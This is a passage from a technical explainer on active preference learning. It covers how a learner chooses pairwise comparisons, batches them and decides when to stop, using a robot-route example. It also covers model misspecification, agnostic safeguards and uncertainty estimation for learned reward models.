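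The same group nevertheless replaced volume removal with information gain in later work. Biyik and colleagues adopted it in their 2024 paper because it gave consistently better results. In 2026, Nadagouda and colleagues also used information gain to choose pairs from a pool, and tested their method on several tasks, including one with a simulated wheeled robot.

### Asking several questions at a time

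Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study complained about the learner's speed. Preparing questions in *batches* shortens the wait, because the learner draws new samples only once per batch. Several people can also answer a batch at the same time if the designer can assume they have the same preferences.

The drawback is that some answers may be redundant. In the example with eight values of t, three questions asked one at a time provide 3 bits and identify t. Three thresholds fixed in advance provide at most 2 bits, and only if they are evenly spaced at 4/16, 8/16 and 12/16. The three individually most informative thresholds are 6/16, 8/16 and 10/16, which together provide 1.81 bits. The loss is worse in a large pool, where the three individually most informative thresholds might all be very close to 8/16. Their answers would nearly always agree, so the batch would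 provide little more than 1 bit.

Searching for the best possible batch is out of the question, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 comparisons from 200. Bıyık and Sadigh first reduce a pool of 500,000 comparisons to the 200 with the highest individual scores, and then try four shortcuts:

- *Greedy selection* takes the ten with the highest scores.
- *Medoid selection* sorts the 200 feature differences into ten clusters and takes the most central comparison from each.
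- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but uses only feature differences on the outer edge of the set, which tend to be further apart.
- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar feature differences, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

The 2024 paper adds a fifth method, based on a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the value of a batch of two comparisons with scores q₁ and q₂ is

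(q₁ × q₂)² × (1 − s²)

where s measures their similarity, from 0 for feature differences that are far apart to 1 for identical ones. Two near-copies with scores of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.99 have a value of 0.013. Replacing one of them with a quite different comparison that scores only 0.7, so that the similarity is 0.1, raises the value to 0.39. The learner builds the batch by repeatedly adding the comparison that increases the value most.

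Every method except greedy selection measures similarity by the distance between feature differences. This isn't quite right, because the feature differences (−4, 2) and (4, −2) are far apart but represent the same two routes in the opposite order. A batch could include both, and the person would then answer the same question twice.

### How many questions a batch costs, and how much time it saves

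Bıyık and Sadigh measured the average computing time per question in five simulated tasks. The range for batches covers all four shortcuts.

| Task | One at a time, seconds | Batches of ten, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5.3–5.7 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 177 | 4.1–4.2 |
| Driving up a hill | 96 | 3.8–4.0 |
| Swimming robot | 189 | 3.8–4.1 |
| Throwing an object | 149 | 3.8–4.3 |

In the 2024 tests, questions asked one at a time took 36 to 146 seconds each, while those asked in batches took about 3 or 4. At 146 seconds each, only one question can be completed in four minutes.

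Both papers acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. The one-at-a-time learner constructed its questions with a slow continuous search, while the batch learners picked theirs from a ready-made pool, so some of the time saved comes from using a pool. The researchers argue that drawing new samples after every answer would be slow even with a pool.

The same difference makes it hard to tell how many extra questions learning in batches requires. In an artificial task where the learner could set the features directly, asking one question at a time gave the best alignment for a given number of questions, followed by smaller batches, larger batches, and random questions. In the landing and throwing tasks, however, asking one at a time did poorly, probably because the continuous search got stuck on mediocre questions. Biyik and colleagues expect asking one at a time to beat batches if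 it also used the pool, but they considered this too slow to test.

The guarantee for batches is weak. Bıyık and Sadigh prove that, with batches of ten, greedy selection and successive elimination need at most ten times as many questions as the bound for asking one at a time. The proof assumes that nine of the ten questions are useless. The remaining one is as good as the question the learner would have asked without batching, because both methods always keep the highest-scoring comparison.

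Among the batch methods, variety helped. In the 2024 tests, each method learned the weights of 100 simulated users per task, usually from 60 questions per user. The determinantal method had the best alignment in every task except landing, where successive elimination came first. Greedy selection was the worst overall. The simulated users never made mistakes, so the tests don't show how the methods compare when people do.

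Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions in each of two tasks, using successive elimination and volume removal. The learned driving looked safe and sensible after about 70 questions, and the throwing after about 100. In the throwing task, some people wanted the robot to aim for the nearer basket and others for the further one. A few of the second group preferred overshooting to hitting the nearer basket. Both tasks had four features, which require at least ten error-free answers to reach a tolerance of 10°. But the researchers judged the results by eye, and nobody answered questions from another method, so the study doesn't show how many questions the batches saved or wasted.

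They used batches of ten throughout, but suggest starting with smaller batches and making them larger later. The first answers are usually the most informative, so the learner gains most from updating quickly at the start.

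## When can the questioning stop?

With eight candidates, generalised binary search always asks three questions, because it continues until only one value of t remains. But a robot that only has to choose one route may know enough sooner. When to stop depends on what the answers are for:

- To identify the cost function, the learner needs to reduce the candidates to one.
- To predict the person's choices, it needs to foresee her answers to the comparisons she might face.
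- To make a single decision, it needs an option that is good enough under every remaining candidate.

If answers are error-free and the pool contains every comparison that matters, predicting all the answers is the same as identifying the candidate. The two goals differ once the designer tolerates a few wrong predictions. For example, when only the candidates 5/16 and 7/16 remain, they predict different answers for just one of the eight pairs in the pool, so a designer who tolerates one wrong prediction can stop there.

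### Candidates that recommend the same route

Suppose the robot has three routes to a bed. The fast route takes 10 minutes and has 10 risk points, the middle route takes 12 minutes and has 4, and the safe route takes 18 minutes and has 2. The table gives the cost of each route, with the lowest in bold.

| t | Fast | Middle | Safe | Routes within 10% of the lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | **10** | 11.5 | 17 | fast |
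| 3/16 | **10** | 10.5 | 15 | fast, middle |
| 5/16 | 10 | **9.5** | 13 | fast, middle |
| 7/16 | 10 | **8.5** | 11 | middle |
| 9/16 | 10 | **7.5** | 9 | middle |
| 11/16 | 10 | **6.5** | 7 | middle, safe |
| 13/16 | 10 | 5.5 | **5** | middle, safe |
| 15/16 | 10 | 4.5 | **3** | safe |

If the true value of t is 5/16, the first two answers leave 5/16 and 7/16 as the possible values, and the middle route is best for both. A third question would still provide one bit of information about t, but it can't change the robot's choice. The same is true for every other value of t, so two questions are always enough.

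A different first question does even better. Suppose the learner starts by asking about the threshold at 4/16. If the person chooses the faster route, only 1/16 and 3/16 remain, and the robot should take the fast route. Otherwise the learner asks about the threshold at 12/16, and the answer is enough to choose the robot's route. This plan averages 1.75 questions, although its first question splits the candidates two against six.

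### Decisions that are good enough

*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives each decision a *region*, the set of candidates for which that decision is good enough. Regions can overlap. If the nurse accepts any route within 10% of the lowest cost, the middle route's region runs from 3/16 to 13/16 and overlaps both other regions. The learner can stop as soon as a single region contains all the remaining candidates.

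EC² can't handle this directly, because it needs groups that don't overlap. Drawing edges only between candidates that have no acceptable route in common doesn't work either. Suppose routes A and B are acceptable under one candidate, B and C under another, and A and C under a third. Any two of these candidates have a route in common, so there are no edges and the learner would stop, even though no route is acceptable under all three.

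Javdani and colleagues therefore use *hyperedges*, which can connect more than two groups. Their method, Hyperedge Cutting or HEC, works as follows:

1. Group the candidates that accept exactly the same decisions. The table gives five groups: 1/16 alone, 3/16 with 5/16, 7/16 with 9/16, 11/16 with 13/16, and 15/16 alone.
2. Draw a hyperedge for every selection of k groups that no single region contains. A selection may include the same group more than once. The hyperedge's weight is the product of the groups' probabilities.
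3. Ask the comparison that is expected to remove the most weight.
4. Stop when no hyperedges are left.

The value of k is one more than the smaller of two numbers: the largest number of decisions that any candidate accepts and the largest number of groups in any region. Here these are 2 and 3, so k is 3. Javdani and colleagues prove that with this k, the hyperedges run out exactly when one decision suits every remaining candidate.

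In the route example, the total weight starts at 0.109. A question at the 8/16 threshold reduces it to 0.008 on average, and one at 10/16 reduces it to 0.012 on average, so HEC starts with 8/16 and always needs two questions. Starting at 10/16 would be slightly better, with an average of 1.625 questions. If the person chooses the safer route, the three remaining candidates all accept the safe route, so the questioning can stop. Otherwise, one more question is enough.

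The paper's guarantee is that HEC's average is at most

k × ln(1 / smallest prior probability) + 1

times that of the best plan, or 22 times for 1,000 equally likely candidates and k = 3. But the proof relies on the theorem by Golovin and Krause that later turned out to be false. The replacement by Al-Thani and colleagues appears to apply here too, and would give a ratio of 87.

HEC's computing time can grow as fast as the number of groups to the power k. Javdani and colleagues reduce it by calculating the total weight of all selections with a formula and subtracting the weight of those that fit inside one region. In a film database with 12 regions, this took 0.07 seconds for k = 3, 2.5 seconds for k = 4 and almost two minutes for k = 5.

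The researchers sorted the database's 1,682 films into overlapping clusters. A simulated user had one film in mind and always correctly identified which of two films was closer to it. The search ended when all the remaining films were in one cluster. The researchers also applied this stopping condition to generalised binary search and EC², so that the comparison with HEC would reflect only the choice of questions. The table gives the average number of questions.

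| Rule for choosing questions | 8 clusters, each film in 2 | 12 clusters, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| HEC | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| EC² | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Generalised binary search | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Best decision after one more answer | 10.3 | 8.8 |

The last rule picks the question that most improves the decision the learner would make next. It did worst with the films, but it matched HEC when a robot had to locate a button by touch, which usually took only two or three tests. HEC assumes that answers contain no errors.

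### Asking about the most expensive confusion

A cutoff of 10% treats a route that costs 11% too much the same as one that costs three times too much. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measure the size of the error instead. They define the *regret* of a route as

regret = cost of the route / cost of the best route

with both costs calculated from the same weights. To compare two candidates, they find the best route for each, calculate its regret under the other candidate's weights, and add the two numbers. They multiply the sum by both candidates' posterior probabilities, and ask the person to compare the best routes of the highest-scoring pair.

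In the example, confusing t = 1/16 with t = 15/16 leads to the most regret. The fast route has a regret of 10/3 (about 3.33) for a person with t = 15/16, and the safe route has a regret of 1.7 for a person with t = 1/16. The learner therefore first asks the person to choose between the fast and safe routes, a comparison with its threshold at t = 8/16. If she chooses the fast route, the learner next asks her to compare it with the middle route, and her answer settles the decision. Information gain would also favor an even split for the first question, but it would still give a positive score to a question that separates 5/16 from 7/16.

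Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules on three simulated tasks, with ten questions per user and 200 repetitions. They measured how much more the learned path cost than the user's best path.

- In a driving task with four features, the two rules did about equally well, although information gain learned the weights more accurately.
- With more features, the median error under information gain was still about 5% after ten questions. The regret rule brought it close to zero after eight.
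- In a task with 18 zones that a robot should seek or avoid, the regret rule nearly always found the best path within five questions. Information gain still had a mean error of about 15% after eight.

In the task with zones, both rules learned the weights equally badly, so good behaviour didn't require accurate weights. The regret rule's questions were also easier in the first driving task, where simulated users answered them correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain. *APReL* (2021), a software library for preference learning, offers both rules and describes regret as a way to find the best behaviour rather than the reward function.

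No people took part in the study. One weakness of the regret rule is that a good decision may not carry over to another task. In the first driving task, the path error in one traffic situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in others, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. In the task with zones, neither error predicted anything about other journeys.

The other weakness is that the ratio depends on where the cost scale starts. If every route began with the same 20-minute wait, no comparison would change, but the fast route's regret for t = 15/16 would fall from 3.33 to 2.65. The designer therefore has to decide which shared costs to count.

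### Questions about neglected features

A learner can also aim its questions at the features it has the least information about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations before they ask for comparisons. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from a bystander. The robot may then infer that the distance to people doesn't matter.

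Their method sorts the features into three groups and builds a new prior from them. It keeps what the demonstrations revealed about features the person attended to, discards what they implied about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. The remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so maximizing information gain automatically leads to questions about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

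In simulations with a robot arm, the new prior improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with a learner that took the demonstrations at face value. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. When the method wrongly classified a feature as neglected, it discarded useful information and started at a disadvantage.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks, under four conditions. The new prior and the explanations each improved learning significantly, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the researchers told participants what should matter in the robot's behavior and gave the method the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore tests how well people can convey a given goal, but doesn't show how well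 the method learns their own preferences.

Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, learning with explanations improved at first and then got worse. The answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

### Questions for choosing a treatment

Giordani, Even and colleagues choose comparisons to support a medical decision in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (October 2026). Two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, dopamine agonists and levodopa, affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and cognition. A clinician compares pairs of outcome profiles, and the learner estimates how she weighs the outcomes.

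For each type of patient, the learner estimates the probability that a patient of that type would prefer the outcome under an agonist to the outcome under levodopa. If this probability is above one half, the agonist is the better choice. The learner selects the comparison with the highest information gain about this probability, averaged over the patients who need a decision.

An example from the paper shows how this differs from learning all the preferences. Suppose a treatment improves mobility in every case, but improves pain in half of the cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other half. A question about pain alone would help predict what the clinician thinks of each case. But the effects on pain cancel out in the average, so under the paper's approximation the answer doesn't help determine which treatment is better.

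Giordani and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 artificial patients based on real records, with about 1.37 million possible comparisons. A simulated clinician gave all the answers. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated probability after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 runs.

| What the questions aim to learn | Tiny treatment effect | Mild effect | Strong effect |
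|---|---|---|---|
| Which treatment is preferable | 1.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| The answer for each pair of outcomes | 1.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| The whole preference rule | 1.3 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 2.9 | 10.6 | 24.3 |

Targeting the decision made a large difference when the treatments had clearly different effects, and none when their effects were nearly identical. With the mild effect, the three targeted methods predicted new comparisons with accuracies within about one percentage point of each other from 80 comparisons on, so a designer who looked only at predictions would have missed the difference. The simulation does not include disagreement among clinicians or the difficulty they may have comparing profiles with 13 entries.

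### Rules for stopping

All three studies used a *fixed budget*, a number of questions set in advance. This is easy to explain to the person, but everyone gets the same number of questions, however quickly their preferences become clear. Under other rules, the stopping point depends on the person's answers.

| Rule | Stop when | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | the learner has asked the set number of questions | the number |
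| Question cost | no question is worth its cost | the prior, the error model and the price of a question |
| Posterior threshold | one decision is good enough with, say, 95% probability | the prior and the error model |
| Regret bound | one decision is acceptable under every remaining candidate | the answers and the list of candidates |

Bıyık and colleagues proposed the rule based on question cost. They subtract each question's cost from its information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies the same rule to a learner that combines comparisons with demonstrations. The cost can reflect how long a question takes or how many similar ones the person has already answered, but the designer has to express it in bits. If the cost were set at half a bit, the learner would still ask the useless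 third question in the route example.

Stopping at this point can be too early if later questions are more informative than the first, although Bıyık and colleagues state that it is optimal. In the hexagon with six candidates, the first question provides only 0.65 bits, so with a penalty of 0.7 bits per question, the learner would ask nothing. If it continued until it had identified the candidate, it would gain 2.6 bits for an average total penalty of 2.3 bits.

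A regret bound limits how much worse the chosen route can be than the best one, which is what matters for the decision. Before asking any questions, the robot can take the middle route, whose cost is at most 50% higher than that of the best route for any of the eight candidates. After the question at 8/16, it can choose a route whose cost is at most 20% higher, and after two questions it can choose the best route. A designer who accepts up to 20% extra cost can therefore stop after one question.

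This bound doesn't depend on the prior, but it requires error-free answers. If people make mistakes, no answer rules out a candidate completely, so the learner has to ignore the improbable ones, and the prior matters again. The score used by Wilde and colleagues also depends on the prior, because it multiplies regret by probability. A low score can mean that a confusion would be harmless, or only that the learner considers it unlikely.

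### How a wrong prior stops the questions too early

Suppose a nurse has t = 5/16, but the designer's prior, taken from the ward for frail patients, gives 15/16 a probability of 90%. For simplicity, these are the only two candidates. The learner asks different comparisons that separate them, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.2. The learner stops when one candidate reaches a probability of 95%.

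Each answer changes the odds by a factor of four. With equal priors, the learner stops when one candidate has three more answers in its favour than the other. With the wrong prior, the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of 15/16, so a mistaken first answer raises them to 36 to 1, or 97%, and ends the search.

With the wrong prior, the learner stops at the wrong candidate for 25% of nurses with t = 5/16, compared with 1.5% under equal priors. It then sends the robot along the safe route, which has a 37% higher cost for these nurses than the middle route. If the learner always asked nine questions, it would choose the wrong candidate only 9% of the time with the same prior, because later answers could correct an early mistake.

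Demonstrations can create a wrong prior of this kind. In a kitchen test by Merker and colleagues, the demonstrations didn't account for the distance to a cat, and the standard learner still carried a knife too close to the cat after ten questions. The researchers didn't test an early-stopping rule, so the study doesn't show how often such a rule would have failed.

One safeguard is to stop only if the learner would also stop under equal priors. In the example with two candidates, this reduces the share of wrong decisions from 25% to 1.6% but raises the average number of questions from 4.6 to 6.5.

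## What if no candidate matches the person?

The guarantees so far assume that the person's cost function is among the candidates. It may not be, either because the designer left out a feature the person cares about or because no cost function describes how she chooses. Statisticians call such a set of candidates *misspecified*.

Suppose a nurse cares almost only about time, with t = 1/16, but also dislikes sending the robot up a staircase, which adds 2 to her cost. The designer didn't record stairs as a feature. In the pool of eight pairs, only the faster route in the pair with its threshold at 8/16 uses stairs. That route would cost her 1.75 less than the safer one without the stairs, but it costs 0.25 more with them, so she chooses the safer route. In the other seven pairs she chooses the faster route.

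No value of t predicts all eight answers, because her choice at 8/16 implies that t is above 8/16 and her choice at 2/16 implies that it is below 2/16. A learner that asked about every pair would eliminate every candidate, and the designer would at least notice that something was wrong.

With generalised binary search, the learner gets no such warning. Her answer at 8/16 removes the four lowest candidates, including 1/16, and her next two answers leave only 9/16, as happened with the person with t = 5/16 who misread the first question. This candidate fits all three of her answers but gives the wrong prediction for the pairs at 2/16, 4/16 and 6/16. The learner never asked about those pairs because the remaining candidates all made the same prediction for them. The learner therefore estimates that one risk point is worth 1.3 minutes to her, when the true figure is about 0.07. The best candidate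 on the list is 1/16, which is wrong about only one pair.

### Why more answers don't help

The nurse made no mistakes, so repeating the question at 8/16 doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with persistent errors. Reweighting with an assumed error rate of 0.2 makes things worse. After the first answer, the learner can alternate between the pairs at 8/16 and 10/16, because one of them always splits the weight most evenly. After eight answers, 9/16 has 97% of the weight.

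Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give an example of the same problem using a robot arm. The person wants the arm to keep cups close to the table, but the robot's features don't include the distance to the table. They argue that tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot's uncertainty covers only which candidate is right, not whether any of them is. The targeted questions of Merker and colleagues have the same limit, because they can redirect attention to a neglected feature only if it is already on the robot's list.

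### Why chosen questions can be worse than random ones

If the learner had drawn pairs at random, it would have favoured 1/16 in the long run, because that candidate contradicts one answer in eight and 9/16 contradicts three in eight. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that a misspecified model harms active learning in two ways, because the learner uses it both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) calls the resulting risk *sampling bias*, in which the learner stops asking about some region before it has detected a detail there.

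*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in a simulated preference experiment. In each question, the simulated person could accept or decline a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner asked 100 questions from a pool of 200 gambles, choosing them either by information gain or at random. Its candidates all came from expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each payoff by its probability.

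When the simulated people followed that theory, both learners ended up with nearly the best possible predictions, and the one that chose its questions got there faster. Other simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices between gambles better, with settings that no candidate could imitate. Across 1,000 simulations of these people, the learner that chose its questions predicted answers systematically worse than the random one. The gap tended to grow with the mismatch between the candidates and the person.

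Assuming that people make more mistakes than they do reduced the harm, but the learner then gets less information from each answer. Sloman and colleagues also suggest mixing in some exploratory questions.

Tang and colleagues split the error of a learned model into three parts. Let f* be the true value that the learner is trying to predict, f̄ the prediction of the best candidate and f̂ the prediction of the candidate it learned. Then

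(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

averaged over the questions that will matter later. The first part depends only on the list of candidates, so no choice of questions can reduce it. The last part can be positive or negative. If the true value is 5 and the best candidate predicts 4, a learned prediction of 3 has a squared error of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while a learned prediction of 5 has an error of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Questions can therefore help by pushing the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's own bias, although the learner can't normally observe that bias.

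Their upper bound on the error is also proportional to the largest ratio between how often a question comes up later and how often the learner asks it. This ratio is infinite for a learner that never asks about the pair at 2/16. If a learner draws half of its questions at random from those that will come up later, the ratio is at most 2, however it chooses the other half. The theorem covers numerical predictions and questions drawn independently, so it doesn't strictly apply to an adaptive learner. But it suggests that asking a modest share of random questions is good protection against large errors.

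Another remedy is to reweight the answers, as *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) does for labelling problems. Suppose the learner asks about the pair at 8/16 half the time and each of the other seven pairs one time in 14, although all eight will be equally common later. It can count each answer about the first pair as 1/4 of an answer and each answer about the others as 7/4. The candidate 1/16 then has a weighted error of 1/8 on average, the same as under random questions. This works only if the learner has some chance of asking about every pair. Pairs it rarely asks about get such large weights that a few answers can dominate the result.

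### Nowak's safeguard

Nowak combines active and random questions in a procedure that is *agnostic*, meaning that its guarantee doesn't require the true cost function to be on the list. For a budget of n questions, it works as follows:

1. Spend a third of the budget on active search, using the version of reweighting with a coin toss between neighbouring comparisons. Call the result h₁.
2. Spend a third on comparisons drawn at random from those that will matter later. Let h₂ be the candidate that contradicts the fewest of these answers.
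3. Spend the last third on random comparisons for which h₁ and h₂ predict different answers.
4. Keep whichever of the two makes fewer errors in step 3.

In the stairs example, active search leads to 9/16, and enough random questions lead to 1/16. The two candidates disagree about the pairs at 2/16, 4/16, 6/16 and 8/16, and the nurse's answers support 1/16 on three of these four pairs. With a total budget of 30 questions, the learner would use the last ten to select 1/16 about 95% of the time, if it breaks ties with a coin toss.

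Questions on which h₁ and h₂ agree can't help choose between them, so step 3 leaves those questions out. Over the whole pool, the two candidates' error rates are 1/8 and 3/8, a gap of 1/4. Among the questions on which they disagree, the rates are 1/4 and 3/4, a gap of 1/2. The number of questions needed to detect a gap is proportional to one over its square, so doubling the gap cuts that number to a quarter.

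Nowak proves that the expected error rate of the final choice is at most

min{ expected error of h₁, expected error of h₂ } + √(3/n)

with no assumptions about the person. The last term is 0.32 for 30 questions and 0.1 for 300, so for the short questionnaires that motivate active learning, the formula promises little. It also compares the result only with h₁ and h₂. If ten random questions are too few to find a good candidate, the procedure may have to choose between two bad ones.

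If the true candidate is on the list and the conditions for reweighting hold, the safeguard roughly triples the number of questions. For eight candidates and an error rate of 0.2, the bound for 95% confidence rises from 102 answers to 305. Nowak notes that the same approach works with any method for choosing questions.

### Competing with the best possible learner

Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, set a more demanding standard. Suppose the best candidate is wrong about a fraction η of the questions, and the learner may return any candidate whose error is at most η + ε. Let m* be the smallest number of questions with which any algorithm could do this reliably, given the same candidates and the same distribution of questions, whatever the answers turn out to be. Their algorithm needs on the order of

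m* × log N

questions for a fixed probability of failure, where N is the number of candidates that differ noticeably from one another. (The m* here belongs to a slightly harder version of the problem, with η and ε changed by constant factors.)

Like reweighting, the algorithm lowers a candidate's weight after each contradiction, in this case by 18%. It differs in two main ways. First, it picks a question at random from many with fairly even splits, rather than always asking the one with the most even split. The answers that no good candidate can explain may be concentrated on that one question, as they are at 8/16.

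Second, it doesn't rely on a group of similar candidates just because they have most of the weight. Price and Zhou show the danger in an example with three candidates and eight questions.

| | Starting weight | Answers to the eight questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.9 | 1111 1111 | 4 |
| Candidate 2 | almost 0.1 | 1111 0000 | 8 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.000001 | 0000 1110 | 1 |
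| Person | | 0000 1111 | |

Candidate 3 is the best but has hardly any weight, so the learner asks the last four questions, where the other two disagree. Candidate 1 is right about all four and candidate 3 is wrong about one, so candidate 3 loses weight relative to candidate 1. The algorithm therefore shortlists the centre of any group with more than about 80% of the weight. It halves that group's weight when choosing further questions, so that the other candidates still affect the choice. At the end it compares the shortlisted candidates in pairs, using random questions on which they disagree, much as in Nowak's last step.

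As with error-free questioning plans, the factor of log N is hard to avoid. Price and Zhou prove, again using set cover, that finding a strategy within a factor of some constant times log N of the optimum is NP-hard in general. The factor can be smaller in special cases, such as when the candidates have a single order, like the values of t, where it falls to about log log(1/ε).

The guarantee applies only if ε is at least a constant times η, and in the version of the theorem that gives numbers, that constant is at least 27,000. The best candidate for the nurse is wrong about one pair in eight, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because earlier work shows that any learner needs at least on the order of d × η²/ε² questions, where d measures how flexible the candidates are. If ε is a tenth of η, this minimum is on the order of 100 × d, and active learning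 loses much of its advantage.

### Answers that no cost function explains

Adding stairs to the list of features would solve the nurse's problem. But some patterns of answers don't fit any cost function. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proposes that people compare two options only on the features that stand out for that pair. For example, someone might look only at the feature on which two routes differ most.

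| Route | Minutes | Risk | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
| B | 14 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| C | 13 | 5 | 1 | 19 |

She prefers A to B because of the minutes, B to C because of the risk, and C to A because of the noise. If she considered every feature equally, she would rank them A, B, C. Her answers are *intransitive*, although a single ranking underlies them. The paper reports that this model works well on real comparisons of shoes and the shapes of legislative districts. That supports the idea that the context of a comparison matters, but doesn't establish how often people's preferences are intransitive.

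Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model to such answers anyway will, with unlimited data, find the cost function whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the true ones. They measure closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. These frequencies affect the result if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but not if it is true and the learner's cost functions can express it, because the fit is then exact for every pair in the data.

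Suppose the person prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. The order the learner recovers then depends on which pair it leaves out.

| Pairs compared | Order learned | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A over C, 94% | 40% |
| A–B and A–C | C, A, B | C over B, 86% | 20% |
| B–C and A–C | B, C, A | B over A, 86% | 20% |

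Any of the three routes can rank first, no matter how many answers the learner collects. If the learner compares all three pairs equally often, it learns the order A, B, C and is off by 23 percentage points on every pair.

Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on artificial data with 16 items. They changed the choice probabilities so that the Bradley-Terry model no longer held but its closest fit stayed the same. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to that fit whether or not the model held. But the average error in the predicted probabilities was 6.6 percentage points with the altered data and 2.8 when the model held.

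Even when the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects how quickly the learner finds the right scores. Pukdee and colleagues measure this effect by *connectivity*, which is low if two possible score functions agree closely on the pairs in the data but differ on the options that matter later. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the connectivity.

They also trained simple reward models on four public datasets of preferences between chatbot replies and tested them on one general-purpose dataset. Two of the training sets focused on safety and had low connectivity to the test questions. Models trained on these were right 74–75% of the time. Training on a third dataset, which had smaller differences in score but much higher connectivity, gave 78%, and training on the same kind of data as the test gave 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure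 agreement with that model, not with people.

### How to detect a bad fit

A learner can't judge its fit from the questions it chose. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) explains that the average error on actively chosen points is a biased estimate of the error on the whole population. In the stairs example, 9/16 has no errors on the questions the learner chose but is wrong about three of the eight pairs in the pool.

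A simple check is to set aside some random comparisons, using them neither to choose questions nor to fit the cost function, and test predictions on them. With ten of these, the candidate 9/16 has less than a 1% chance of predicting every answer correctly. Smaller problems are harder to detect. The candidate 1/16 would pass the same test 26% of the time, although it leaves out the stairs.

Bobu and colleagues' robot estimates how consistently the person seems to follow each candidate while it learns the weights. If this estimate is low for every candidate, the robot infers that its features are incomplete. They tested this check on demonstrations and physical corrections, but the consistency parameter plays the same role in comparisons. The check also depends on varied questions. If the learner keeps asking about the pairs at 8/16 and 10/16, the nurse appears to follow 9/16 perfectly.

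Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its candidates are flexible enough to explain most of what the person does. With random questions, the nurse looks like someone with t = 1/16 who makes a mistake one time in eight. Repeating the comparisons that the best candidate gets wrong can help distinguish the two. If she pressed the wrong button, she will usually correct it the second time, but if she objects to the stairs, she will do so again. In that case, the designer can look for what the routes she rejects have in common, or ask her.

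## Do chosen comparisons beat random ones for large learned reward models?

A designer can add stairs to a list of route features, but nobody can list everything that makes a chatbot's reply good. Developers of language models therefore let a neural network, called a *reward model*, learn the cost function. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score well.

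The learner can't apply generalised binary search directly to a large reward model, because every setting of the network's parameters is a candidate and it can't list them all and count how many each answer would rule out. It has to approximate its uncertainty instead, and the approximation may be poor. Retraining a large network after every answer would also be slow, so the learner usually picks a large batch of comparisons at once. Random selection avoids this work, so choosing comparisons is worthwhile only if it does noticeably better.

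### Approximating a network's uncertainty

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses small reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 parameters. Describing the learner's uncertainty about all of them with a bell-shaped distribution requires a table of variances and covariances with 29 million entries. For a network with a billion parameters, the table would have 10¹⁸ entries.

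The usual substitute is an *ensemble* of separately trained networks, often five, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Dropout*, which takes less compute, trains one network and randomly switches off some of its units for each prediction, so that repeated predictions differ. Zhou and Biyik cite evidence that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

Their own method, PreferenceEKF, assumes that a few directions in the space of parameters are enough to describe the uncertainty:

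1. Train the network on a small set of answered comparisons and record how its parameters change.
2. Find the 200 directions that best capture these changes.
3. Start with a bell-shaped distribution over movements in those directions.
4. Sample 100 networks from the distribution and ask the comparison with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Return to step 4.

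The table now has 40,000 entries. Each update uses only the latest answer, while the other methods tested retrain on all the answers so far. Training was about five times as fast as with an ensemble of five networks.

### Shrinking the overall uncertainty

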